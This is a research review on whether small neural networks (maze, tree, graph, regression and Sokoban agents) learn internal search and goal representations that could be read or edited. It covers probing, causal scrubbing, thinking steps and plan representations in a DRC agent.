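In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose (2023) focused on reading an agent's objective, as a step towards changing it. They define an objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions leading to its target outcome, whether or not that mechanism is a search. They studied networks that steer a mouse through a maze. One had learned to go to the cheese, while another had trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner and had learned to go to the corner instead. Colognese and Jose trained probes, typically on 1,500 maze images, to read the cheese's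 location from different layers. In the middle and later layers, the probes scored higher on the cheese-seeking network than on the corner-seeking one or an untrained one. The cheese-seeking network's later layers also carried information about the mouse's location, but little about a red gem that was irrelevant to reaching the cheese.

This was enough to guess which of two objects the network was seeking. But the probes also scored well on the mouse's own location, which is not a goal. Colognese and Jose note that their method cannot distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. It also fails on the corner-seeking network, because every network they tested tracked the corner. They had described the probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, until a commenter pointed out that the raw image always contains at least as much information about the cheese as any layer computed from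 it. The probes measure how easily a simple model can read that information.

Colognese's *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* (2024) works out on paper where a goal might sit. A thermostat with target temperature T* can be a network with two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(T* − T) and h₂ = ReLU(T − T*)

where T is the room's temperature and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The thermostat heats the room if h₁ is at least as large as h₂, and cools it otherwise. With a target of 20 degrees, the number 20 sits in the network as a constant. But doubling every number going into the hidden units and halving every number coming out gives a thermostat that behaves identically and stores 40. An engineer who took the 40 for the target temperature would be wrong. To read the goal, one has to work out how the network's function treats its inputs.

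The notes also describe a maze agent that simulates each possible plan and scores the outcome with

V = −(|x_mouse − x_star| + |y_mouse − y_star|)

so that the best outcome has the mouse on a yellow star. Swapping weights in the first layer of this value function would send the agent to a red gem and leave its knowledge of the maze intact. (The notes name the mouse's and the gem's weights, but the star's and the gem's are the ones that have to change places.) Colognese did not build this agent. It has a separate value function because Colognese gave it one, so it illustrates what successful retargeting would look like without making it any more likely that training produces something similar.

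*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) had some success editing a trained network. It identified 11 channels, grids of activations laid out like the maze, that seemed to track the cheese. The experimenters then wrote a positive value into a channel near a chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing a single channel gave an average normalised probability of 0.647 that the network would follow the path to that square. Editing all 11 raised this to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the edits missed.

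This comes close to changing a route planner's destination, since one kind of edit works for squares all over the maze. But the edit makes the network respond roughly as if the cheese had moved, rather than giving it a new kind of target. The result also doesn't require search, since a network that followed a cheese signal by heuristics would respond the same way.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) aimed at a more thorough change. Its author trained an agent on a small grid with coloured keys, switching the main reward between the blue key and the purple key every 15 rounds of data collection. At first the agent needed more than one phase to learn either task, but later it usually earned between 0.9 and 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 by the end of each phase. The author took this as a sign of a modular goal representation and planned to edit it so that the agent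 would seek, for example, a yellow key. The post reports only the training and leaves finding and editing the representation as next steps. Quick switching is good evidence that something carries over between phases, but this could be the ability to get around the grid and pick up keys, so it does not establish that the colour preference is stored in one editable place.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes the most direct attempt, which used a transformer of about 5 million weights trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and the experimenter hoped that so many subgoals would encourage long-range reasoning that could be redirected. Probes for the agent's likely goals were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the surroundings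 and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

Editing the weights worked better. *Searching for Goals*, another version of the same write-up, describes how the experimenter trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, with a penalty on changing the weights. The experimenter then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, were enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

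This is not clearly retargeting, because the transplanted weights came from training on the new goal. The penalty also favored small changes, so a compact edit is not strong evidence that the agent had a compact goal to begin with. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do in the ordinary game, so the transplant may only have strengthened those habits. The write-up concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "reflexes" and no redirectable long-range reasoning. Different goals appeared to have their own sets of weights, with no shared place where an engineer could write in an arbitrary goal.

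None of these experiments started from a search already located inside the network, so none tested the proposal as Wentworth stated it. The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for such a test because the evidence that it plans is much stronger. Researchers have made it take different routes by editing its plans, but this doesn't change its goal, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* judges that the puzzle makes retargeting the agent infeasible.

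## Small networks trained on mazes, trees and regression

None of the goal-editing experiments had a search that someone already understood. One way to get one is to train a small network on a problem with well-known solution methods and find out which method it learned. A person can solve a maze by exploring from the start, working backward from the exit, or blocking off dead ends. Each method produces different intermediate results, so an experimenter knows what to look for in the activations.

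### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. Each tree starts at a root, every node leads to at most two others, and a node that leads to none is a leaf. The input lists the connections in random order, followed by a goal leaf and the root. The network has to output the nodes on the path from root to goal, finding each one in a single forward pass without writing out intermediate steps. The network had six layers and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

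The network works backward from the goal to the root. For example, if a tree has the connections 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→8, 5→6 and 5→7, and the goal is 7, it isn't obvious from the root whether to go to 2 or 3. Working backward from 7 involves no such choice, because no node has more than one parent.

The network's first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of the 7 in "5→7" then stores both numbers. The network also copies the goal to the last position of the input, where it makes its prediction. In each later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) finds the connection that ends in the node reached so far and copies that node's parent.

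| After layer | Connection used | Chain at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7 |
| 2 | 5→7 | 7, 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 7, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 1→2 | 7, 5, 2, 1 |

The chain has reached the root, and the network outputs 2, the node just below it. The network then runs again with 2 added to the path and outputs 5.

Probes supported the first stage. At the positions of child nodes, a probe for the whole connection scored 0.11 (out of 1) before the first layer and 1.00 after it. To test what the later heads carry, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an activation with one from another input where, if the hypothesis is right, it should mean the same thing. In the example, layer 3 should contribute only "node 2". An experimenter can therefore take layer 3's output from a different tree, with a different goal, as long as node 2 is also two steps above the goal there. If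 the swap does damage, the head was carrying something else. The score is

performance recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the prediction error of the network after the swap, of uniform guessing, and of the untouched network. With made-up errors of 0.2, 2.8 and 0.1, it comes to 2.6/2.7, or 96%. For paths of up to five steps, the real network recovered close to 100%.

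A six-layer network can climb at most five steps this way, because the first layer only prepares the connections. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose tokens carry no useful information, such as commas, and joins them to the main chain where they overlap. If the last position holds B→C→G and a comma holds A→E→B, one copying step extends the chain to A. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on five-step paths, and a large effect on longer ones.

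When these mechanisms are not enough, the network favors children of the current node that are not leaves. This heuristic works fairly well because long paths in these trees tend to have few branches. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that list the connections from the leaves upward, although the training data also included other orders, for which they expect minor variations.

The network meets the first two of the five claims, since it computes later nodes of the path and uses them to determine the next one. It does not meet the third, because going up a tree never requires a choice and the network never compares routes. Its goal is a token in the input, so there is no stored objective to find. It can take any leaf as its goal, as Wentworth's route-finder would.

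### Graphs with several possible routes

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task for a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps. It splits finding the path from root to goal into two steps, first tracing the path up from the goal and then reversing it. Ma and Sojoudi object that trees require little genuine search. In a general graph, a node can have several parents, and routes can loop or reach dead ends.

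Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, asked when a transformer learns to tell whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this if the graph's diameter, the longest distance between connected points, is at most 3^L, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The method is equivalent to taking powers of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two points are directly linked. Multiplying the table by itself shows which points are two steps apart, and further multiplications show connections between points farther apart.

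Whether a network learns this method depends on its training examples. Graphs within the 3^L limit push it towards the method, while graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact method too. This is consistent with *The Depth Ceiling*, where language models failed to learn from deep problems.

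*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, however, found that its networks had more trouble learning as the graphs grew. Larger networks did no better, and letting networks write out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem either.

Ma and Sojoudi's theory concerns *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it ends, backs up, and tries the next. Their transformer writes out each move, including the moves back, so the search is external by the definitions used here. The look-ahead before each move happens inside the network. In their k-layer design, the first two layers record which points are one step away, and each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance. The last layer checks whether the target is within that distance of any unvisited neighbour. Counting the step to the neighbour, this gives the look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps mentioned earlier, or 9 for six layers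 and 33 for eight. The check gives only a yes or no, so if two neighbours lead to the target, the network takes the one with the lower number, even if the other route is shorter.

Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights of this design by hand, and they don't show that training would produce them. Their result about learning covers only the two-layer version, which does depth-first search without the longer look-ahead. Even there, they fixed the first layer and trained only the part of the second that determines which positions attend to which.

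Every training example uses the same graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub with K dead-end neighbours, and the target is not connected to anything. The written trace visits each neighbour of the hub in turn, returns to the hub after each, and then backs out. The node numbers are shuffled so that every relabelling is equally likely, which prevents the network from memorising particular nodes. Ma and Sojoudi proved that, under these conditions and with suitable starting weights, the network's error approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In their experiment, with 16 nodes and K = 8, the trained network chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

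The network generalised impressively from one graph, but it learned by copying a search that someone else had carried out. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a transformer without a demonstration. The transformer acts step by step in a tree and gets a reward only at the end. It still learns depth-first search, with one attention head suppressing actions already tried and another detecting failures and triggering a step back. The policy also carries over from shallow trees to deep ones. This is better evidence that search can emerge from rewarding results, though here too the network tries candidates by acting on them rather than comparing them internally.

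### Maze solvers

In May 2023 a team led by Michael Ivanitskiy at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, set out to study mesa-optimization in transformers that solve mazes. Their launch post, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, lists things they might find in the networks, including heads that attend to neighbouring squares, several paths explored in parallel, and a representation of squares the path will visit later. They hoped to eventually edit the network's goal, but thought it fairly plausible that the networks would learn no systematic search.

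*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results. The transformer receives the maze as a shuffled list of connected squares, with a start and a target, and outputs a path. The best network, with about 9.6 million weights, found exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6-by-6 mazes without loops. A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, found exactly the right path in 24.2% of the same mazes but reached the target in 94.5% of them, often by jumping through walls.

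Linear probes could reconstruct most of a maze's walls from the better network's activations at the single token that marks the start of the path. They worked best at the second of its twelve layers. The probes recovered inner walls as well as outer walls, which are present in every maze and so can be predicted without the activations. In the smaller network, one attention head attended mostly to squares one step from the current position along the maze's corridors.

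The map recovered by the probes shows walls, which the input already lists, rather than the squares the path would visit later, so it does not establish even the first claim. The wall-jumping is further reason to doubt that the network plans, because a network that compared legal routes would be unlikely to propose an illegal one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had not yet run interventions, but they found that the map became clearer during the same periods of training in which performance improved most, which hints that the network uses the map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) followed up with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, and identified features for individual connections in the maze. Even if the network relies on these features to choose its steps, how it turns the map into a route is still unexplained.

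Recurrent networks looked more promising, because they can run for more iterations on harder mazes. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested DT-Net, a recurrent network that takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the path. DT-Net was trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, but with 3,000 iterations it solved all 100 test mazes at each size, up to 99 by 99.

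DT-Net did worse after two other changes to the mazes, which suggests that it had not learned a general method for finding shortest paths. In training, the start was always at a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the mazes contained loops, and running the network for longer did not help.

DT-Net's failures on loops suggested that it had learned *dead-end filling*, which repeatedly blocks any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. Suppose a corridor runs S–a–b–T, with a side passage b–c–d. The algorithm blocks d first, then c, leaving the path. Now add a second route from a to b, a–e–f–b. Every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm never blocks any of them, and its answer includes both routes. DT-Net made the same mistake.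 Across 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

All of those mazes started at a dead end. DT-Net often fails from other starting points, where dead-end filling still works, so Knutson and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the method only approximately. Adding a few mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

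Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be *goal misgeneralization*, in which a network stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. I am more cautious about attributing any goal to the network. Dead-end filling returns the shortest path in a loop-free maze only because no other path remains, without proposing a route or measuring its length. A network could therefore solve mazes a hundred times larger in area than its training mazes even if none of the claims about comparing plans were true of it.

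### Regression as mesa-optimization

The word "mesa-optimizer" has been applied most directly to networks that don't find paths at all.

 von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence in which each element is a fixed matrix W times the one before, plus some noise. Every sequence has its own W, so the network can't memorise it and has to estimate it from the elements seen so far. The usual way is to look for the matrix Φ with the smallest squared error on those elements:

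L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖²

One step of gradient descent from a first guess Φ₀, with step size η, gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σ (s_{i+1} − Φ₀ s_i) s_iᵀ

and the prediction for the next element is Φ₁ times the latest one. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where W is simply the number 2, and let Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1. The errors are 2 and 4. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 and adding gives 10, so Φ₁ = 1 and the prediction is 4, when the right answer is 8. A second step would raise Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6.

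An attention layer can make the same prediction without storing Φ. It adds up the past errors, weighting each by how well its input matches the latest element, which gives 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can do this. When they trained such a layer on inputs that already paired neighbouring elements, it learned the one-step update almost exactly.

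Ordinary seven-layer transformers learned on their own to pair the elements. Their errors closely matched those of seven steps of a more elaborate version of the method, and probes predicted the next element more accurately from later layers. This is weaker evidence than the match for a single layer, because different methods can make similar errors.

von Oswald and colleagues call the learned mechanism a mesa-optimizer because training produced it. An earlier paper from the group, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, had used the term in the same way, and it set off an argument in the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about it. One commenter, davidad, took the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another, nostalgebraist, called the label vacuous. The layer computes one formula, which happens to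 be the gradient step for squared error, and nobody could switch it to a different objective. Under absolute error, for instance, the errors of 2 and 4 would count equally, and the layer has no setting for that.

Another objection in the same discussion was that a network fitting a regression doesn't consider consequences in the world. It adjusts an estimate to fit past data, whereas most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that choose actions for their effects. The reply was that Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't mention consequences, and that gradient descent on a network's weights doesn't take them into account either, yet people still call it an optimizer.

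The reply is right about the definition, but nostalgebraist's objection still holds because the definition does require an objective represented inside the system. The layer's arithmetic reduces squared error, but no one has found squared error represented as a separate quantity that the network uses. The result therefore does not establish the fourth claim, and the first three concern future actions, of which this task has none. The result does weaken the argument that optimization inside a forward pass is too inefficient for training to produce.

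### What carries over to other networks

Networks like these show that training can produce a multi-step procedure inside a forward pass, but not how often it does so when shortcuts would also solve the problem. Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the connections to rule out easy shortcuts. A language model trained on ordinary text has many shortcuts available, and path-finding is a tiny part of what it learns.

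These small networks are more useful for working out how to look for learned search. In the tree network, some of the partial paths were stored at commas, so a probe applied only at the last position would have missed them. DT-Net shows that behavioural tests can mislead, since its success on much larger problems did not mean that it compared routes. *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests that a network known to search could serve as a "model organism" for further experiments. The tree network can serve as one for tests of look-ahead, but not for tests of retargeting, because its goal is an input token that anyone can edit.

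The tree and graph networks also receive the whole problem as a list of connections. In most games, including the Sokoban agent's, a network has to work out what each action will change, and no input token specifies its goal.

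## Behavioural tests on a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A push that looks like progress can also make the level unsolvable, for example when a box on the nearest target blocks the only way to another target.

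Most of the Sokoban studies use the network from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). The levels in that paper have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid, including the outer wall, and the agent sees the whole board at every move. It learns from reward alone, mainly 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every move.

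They called the network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory consists of grids of activations laid out like the board. Each layer updates a square from the board, the layer below and its own earlier activations, looking only at that square and its immediate neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times per move. If f is one run of the stack, i_t is the encoded board at move t, and s is the memory, then

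s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

This gives nine sequential layers of computation before each move. The memory s_t carries over to the next move, so the agent can continue an unfinished computation after moving. A shortcut sends the average and maximum of each grid to every square. An output layer turns the grids into probabilities for the possible moves. The network has no built-in model of the game's rules or built-in procedure for trying out moves.

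### Inferring planning from performance

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, asking whether the network behaves as a planner should by handling unfamiliar levels, learning from little data and performing better when given more time to compute. They argued that a definition of planning that requires explicit simulation might exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

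They compared it with several other networks, including three whose structure imitates a planning method. I2A simulates futures with a learned model, ATreeC builds a small tree, and VIN imitates a standard method for computing the value of each square.

| Network | New levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
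| Convolutional network (no memory) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory not laid out as a grid) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

DRC(3,3) also generalised well. When Guez and colleagues trained it on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its solve rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. Although DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, its solve rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

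One would expect this from a network that works out each level afresh, but also from one that has learned good local rules. A DRC uses the same weights at every square, so anything it learns about a box beside a wall applies to every such box, however many there are. The LSTM in the table also has three layers run three times per move, and its poor results suggest that much of the DRC's advantage comes from its grid layout. DT-Net, the maze solver that approximately fills in dead ends, doesn't compare routes, yet it handled far larger mazes than it had trained on.

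A more informative test is to give the agent extra time before it acts. Guez and colleagues made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these *thinking steps*, the board stays the same but the network keeps updating its memory. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while an LSTM without the grid layout did not improve. A network that had finished its computation at the first step would not benefit from the delay.

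Guez and colleagues made the medium levels by generating new levels and keeping only those that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped before every move. Carrying a computation from one move to the next is especially likely to help on these levels, so the size of the gain may not be typical. Ordinary levels leave little room for any gain, since DRC(3,3) already solves 99% of them.

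### What six thinking steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and studied the effect in more detail. Without thinking steps, it solved 76.6% of medium levels. Six thinking steps raised this by 4.7 percentage points, and going from six to 16 lowered it slightly. The 4.7 points are a net gain, because six thinking steps turned failure into success on 6.9% of levels and success into failure on 2.2%. On another 19% of levels, the agent succeeded both times but earned more reward with the thinking steps, usually by finishing in fewer moves.

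Bush and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in a DRC agent they trained separately, so the effect is not specific to one network.

In one of the newly solved levels, the agent without extra time first pushes box C one square to the right. Then, while trying to get box A to its target, it blocks box B's path and makes the level unsolvable. After six thinking steps, it starts with A instead, which leaves room for B and then C.

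Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, found a similar pattern across all the levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but not without them. On these levels, the agent takes longer to place its first three boxes after thinking, but places the fourth sooner. (A forum summary with the same title describes the time for the fourth box as barely changing.) The agent seems to be greedy by default, and extra thinking time makes it less so.

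Taufeeque and colleagues think that preventing a disastrous push in the first few moves explains some, but not all, of the effect of thinking steps. Even without thinking steps, the first box reaches its target after more than six moves on average, so they argue that in many cases the agent must be finding a better solution, not just avoiding an early mistake. This argument isn't conclusive, because a fatal push can come well before any box reaches a target. In the three-box example, the order of the first pushes already determines the outcome.

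The extra time does not always help. On another level, the agent needs no detour if it acts immediately, but after six thinking steps it pushes B first and has to go back for A. A program that kept its best complete solution so far would not get worse with more time, so the cases where the DRC does worse are evidence against that kind of search, though not against an approximate one.

The benefit of thinking steps appeared early, mostly within the first 70 million steps of training. Over the rest of training, it kept growing on the hardest levels but shrank on the medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network was learning better heuristics for the medium levels, so it needed the extra time less. If so, the same agent relies on heuristics in some levels and on longer computation in others, and a test on easy levels could miss the longer computation.

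### Pacing before the first push

The agent sometimes walks in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points with every move, so a four-move circle wastes 0.4 points unless it helps the agent later. But finishing a level earns 10 points, and the agent's memory keeps updating while it walks. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that the agent paces to get more computation before it makes a push that it can't undo.

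The timing of the cycles fits this explanation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that half of the cycles begin by the fourth step of a level. The average is step 8.3 because a few begin much later. When the researchers forced the agent to think for six steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared.

They also tested individual cycles, recording 13,702 of them on medium levels after merging any that overlapped. Each time the agent was about to walk a cycle of N moves, they made it stand still for N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then did exactly what it would have done after walking the cycle, for at least the next 30 steps. The median solution to an ordinary training level is also 30 steps long. If the walking itself had mattered, for instance by showing the network the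 board with the player in different places, standing still should not have worked so well.

Thinking steps were not a perfect substitute for cycles. The agent went the next N steps without starting a new cycle in 98.8% of cases after a real cycle of N moves, but in 82.4% of cases after N thinking steps. Some cycles may be mistakes that extra time doesn't prevent, which would also explain why thinking steps removed only about 60% of early cycles in the weaker DRC(1,1).

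Even if pacing helps by giving the agent extra time, training may not have produced pacing because of that benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the ResNet almost never walks in cycles, so training was long enough to remove them if they did much harm. But a ResNet has no memory. If it returned to an earlier position, it would tend to make the same choice again and repeat the cycle forever. Cycles would therefore have harmed the ResNet much more, and training would have selected against them more strongly. The DRC might walk in cycles because no box has a settled route yet and several moves look about equally good. It would still benefit from the delay, even if training had never specifically rewarded it for pacing. Probes that read the agent's plan show that the plan improves faster during cycles than at similar moments in other levels, but both explanations predict this.

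An agent can also use its ordinary moves as computing time. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compares Sokoban agents that carry their memory from move to move with agents that do not. All of them run through their layers only once per move, and the two kinds were compared at three budgets, with computation per move kept roughly equal. The agents with memory did better at every budget and needed only two to four layers to reach their best results, while those without memory kept improving as layers were added, up to 16 at the largest budget. Probes showed that a two-layer agent began levels with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent but caught up within a few moves. It also performed almost as well.

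The whole board is always visible, so these agents do not need memory to keep track of hidden boxes. They could still use memory just to stick with a decision, such as which box to push next. The fact that the two-layer agent's plan catches up is better evidence that the computation itself continues across moves.

### Levels larger than the training grid

Search procedures usually work on problems of any size, given enough time. DRC(3,3) cannot run on larger levels because its output layer accepts only a 10-by-10 grid, but the layers before it have no such limit. Taufeeque and colleagues found that four grids of activations in the last of these layers, one for each direction, indicate the agent's next move. They replaced the output layer with a simple formula that combines these activations using seven fitted numbers. The formula's moves matched those of the original output layer 83% of the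 time, so the modified agent may fail some levels that the original network would have solved.

One test used levels that people had designed, many with more than four boxes. Without thinking steps, the agent solved 59 of the 480 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It solved 180 of the 482 levels that fit within the original grid, so size was only part of the difficulty. Of the 59 large levels it solved, 56 came from three of the easier collections, *Simple sokoban*, *Sokoban Jr. 1* and *Sokoban Jr. 2*. It solved none of the 48 large levels in the collection called *Sokoban*.

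The agent solved one large level from another collection only after 128 thinking steps, more than twenty times the number that worked best on the medium levels. It solved a different level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. For most collections, two to four steps helped somewhat, and adding more did not help further.

Taufeeque and colleagues also built levels in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through zig-zagging lanes. It solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares, with five lanes, but failed at 16 by 16 and above. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes and then could not find the rest of the way.

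Adding a lane makes the route longer without adding much choice, so a conventional search would need more time but no different method. The DRC's failure therefore suggests a limit on how far ahead it can plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the failure to activations that fade as a planned route gets longer. Multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. The improvement from such a simple change suggests that the network had learned a procedure for extending routes, but one tuned to the distances in its training levels.

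The agent can fail on small levels too. In one training level, it puts a box on a target, takes it off to put a second box there, and keeps swapping the two. Planners that work on each subgoal separately are prone to this kind of mistake, known as Sussman's anomaly. A search that compared complete solutions would find that one of the boxes needs a different target. Taufeeque and colleagues found that such cases are rare.

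### Heuristics that take several passes

The main alternative explanation to search is a heuristic that needs several passes to converge. Suppose the network marks every square from which a box could still reach a target, starting at the target and extending the marks by one square per layer. On a winding board, the marks may not reach a distant box before the first move, so the agent pushes that box in a direction that only looks good. With a few thinking steps first, the marks would reach the box and the agent would push it correctly. This agent would do better with more time and pace less after a delay, even though it never compares two plans.

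Taufeeque and colleagues counter that the shortcut in the DRC spreads information across the board at once, so the network should not need time for it to travel square by square. They also note that the ResNet processes much more of the board in a single pass and still plays worse. They call this weak evidence, which seems right. The shortcut passes on only the average and maximum of each grid, which can indicate that a route is blocked somewhere but not where. The ResNet also differs from the DRC in many other ways.

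The researchers compared the DRC more directly with A*, the method from the route-planner example. Here each point that A* explores, or *node*, is an arrangement of the player and boxes. Their version estimates the remaining distance by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. If the DRC searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* explores more nodes, but there was no clear correlation. Levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer optimal solutions.

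This fits a process that extends one route step by step, because the time would then depend on the route's length and not on the number of alternatives. It also fits a search that extends many routes at once, which a network that updates every square in parallel could do. A* might expand thousands of nodes to explore alternatives that such a network handles in a single pass, or that a better heuristic rules out immediately. The missing correlation is therefore evidence against a search like this particular A*, but it is little evidence for or against other kinds of search.

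Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the behaviour strongly suggests search, but conceded that they could not rule out multi-step heuristics. The concession is easier to defend than the conclusion. The thinking-step and pacing results show that the agent does useful computation over time, but none of the tests establishes even the first of the five claims, which requires finding future actions in the activations.

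The level with boxes A, B and C shows why more tests of the same kind would not be enough. During the six thinking steps, the network might draft a solution that starts with C, detect that B gets stuck, and switch to one that starts with A. Or information about B's route might take six steps to reach the part of the memory that determines the first push. Either way, the agent stands still for six steps and then pushes A. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to read the memory during those steps and look for an abandoned draft.

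## Reading and editing the Sokoban agent's plans with probes

Bush and colleagues tested each part of their definition of planning in turn. First they guessed which facts a planning agent would need to represent, and trained probes to read them from the network's memory. Then they tracked the readings while the agent worked on a level, looking for bad plans that it dropped or improved. Finally they edited the representations to see whether the agent would carry out a different plan.

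The Sokoban agent is a DRC(3,3) that solves 97.3% of new levels. The boards leave out the outer wall, so the grid is 8 by 8, and each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square.

### A plan laid out on the board

A plan could be stored as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues checked for this by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only somewhat better than probes trained on the raw board, so the network probably doesn't store its plan as a list.

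The plan resembles a map that records two concepts for each square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either takes the value NEVER if the agent won't do so. Suppose the agent is going to push a box right twice, onto a target. The box push direction is then RIGHT on the box's square and on the next one, and NEVER on the target, where the box will stay. These labels describe what this agent goes on to do, whether or not its moves are good, so the experimenters had to run each level to the end before labeling it.

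The main probe reads one square at a time. It takes the 32 numbers g stored there and computes a score for each of the five values,

l_k = w_k · g

where w_k is a list of 32 weights for value k, and it answers with the value that scores highest. With only 160 weights and no access to the rest of the board, the probe can succeed only if the network has already stored the answer at that square. The baseline is the same kind of probe given the raw description of the square, such as wall, floor or box.

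About 90% of squares have the label NEVER for box pushes, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always predicting NEVER. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). For the value UP, P is the share of the probe's UP predictions that are correct, and R is the share of true UP squares that it finds. In the middle layer, the probes on the network scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four push directions. The baseline scored 0 on three of them and 0.31 on the fourth. Giving the probes the eight surrounding squares as well raised the baseline to about 0.4 but barely improved the probes on the network, which suggests that the information is stored at the square itself. Scores for agent approach direction were a little lower, at 0.80 to 0.84 in the last layer. These results are enough to support the first of the five claims, that the network represents future actions.

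### Drafts and revisions

An experimenter can draw the probe's prediction for each square as an arrow on the board. The arrows usually join up into routes from boxes to targets, and they often show a complete solution early in the level. The network runs through its layers three times per move, and each run is called a *tick*. By redrawing the arrows after every tick, the experimenter can watch a plan develop.

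Bush and colleagues did this on levels they designed to make the process easy to see. Some routes grew forward from a box, while others grew backward from a target until they met a box or another route. Several routes could grow during the same tick because the network updates all the squares at once. The researchers compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, a standard method that searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet.

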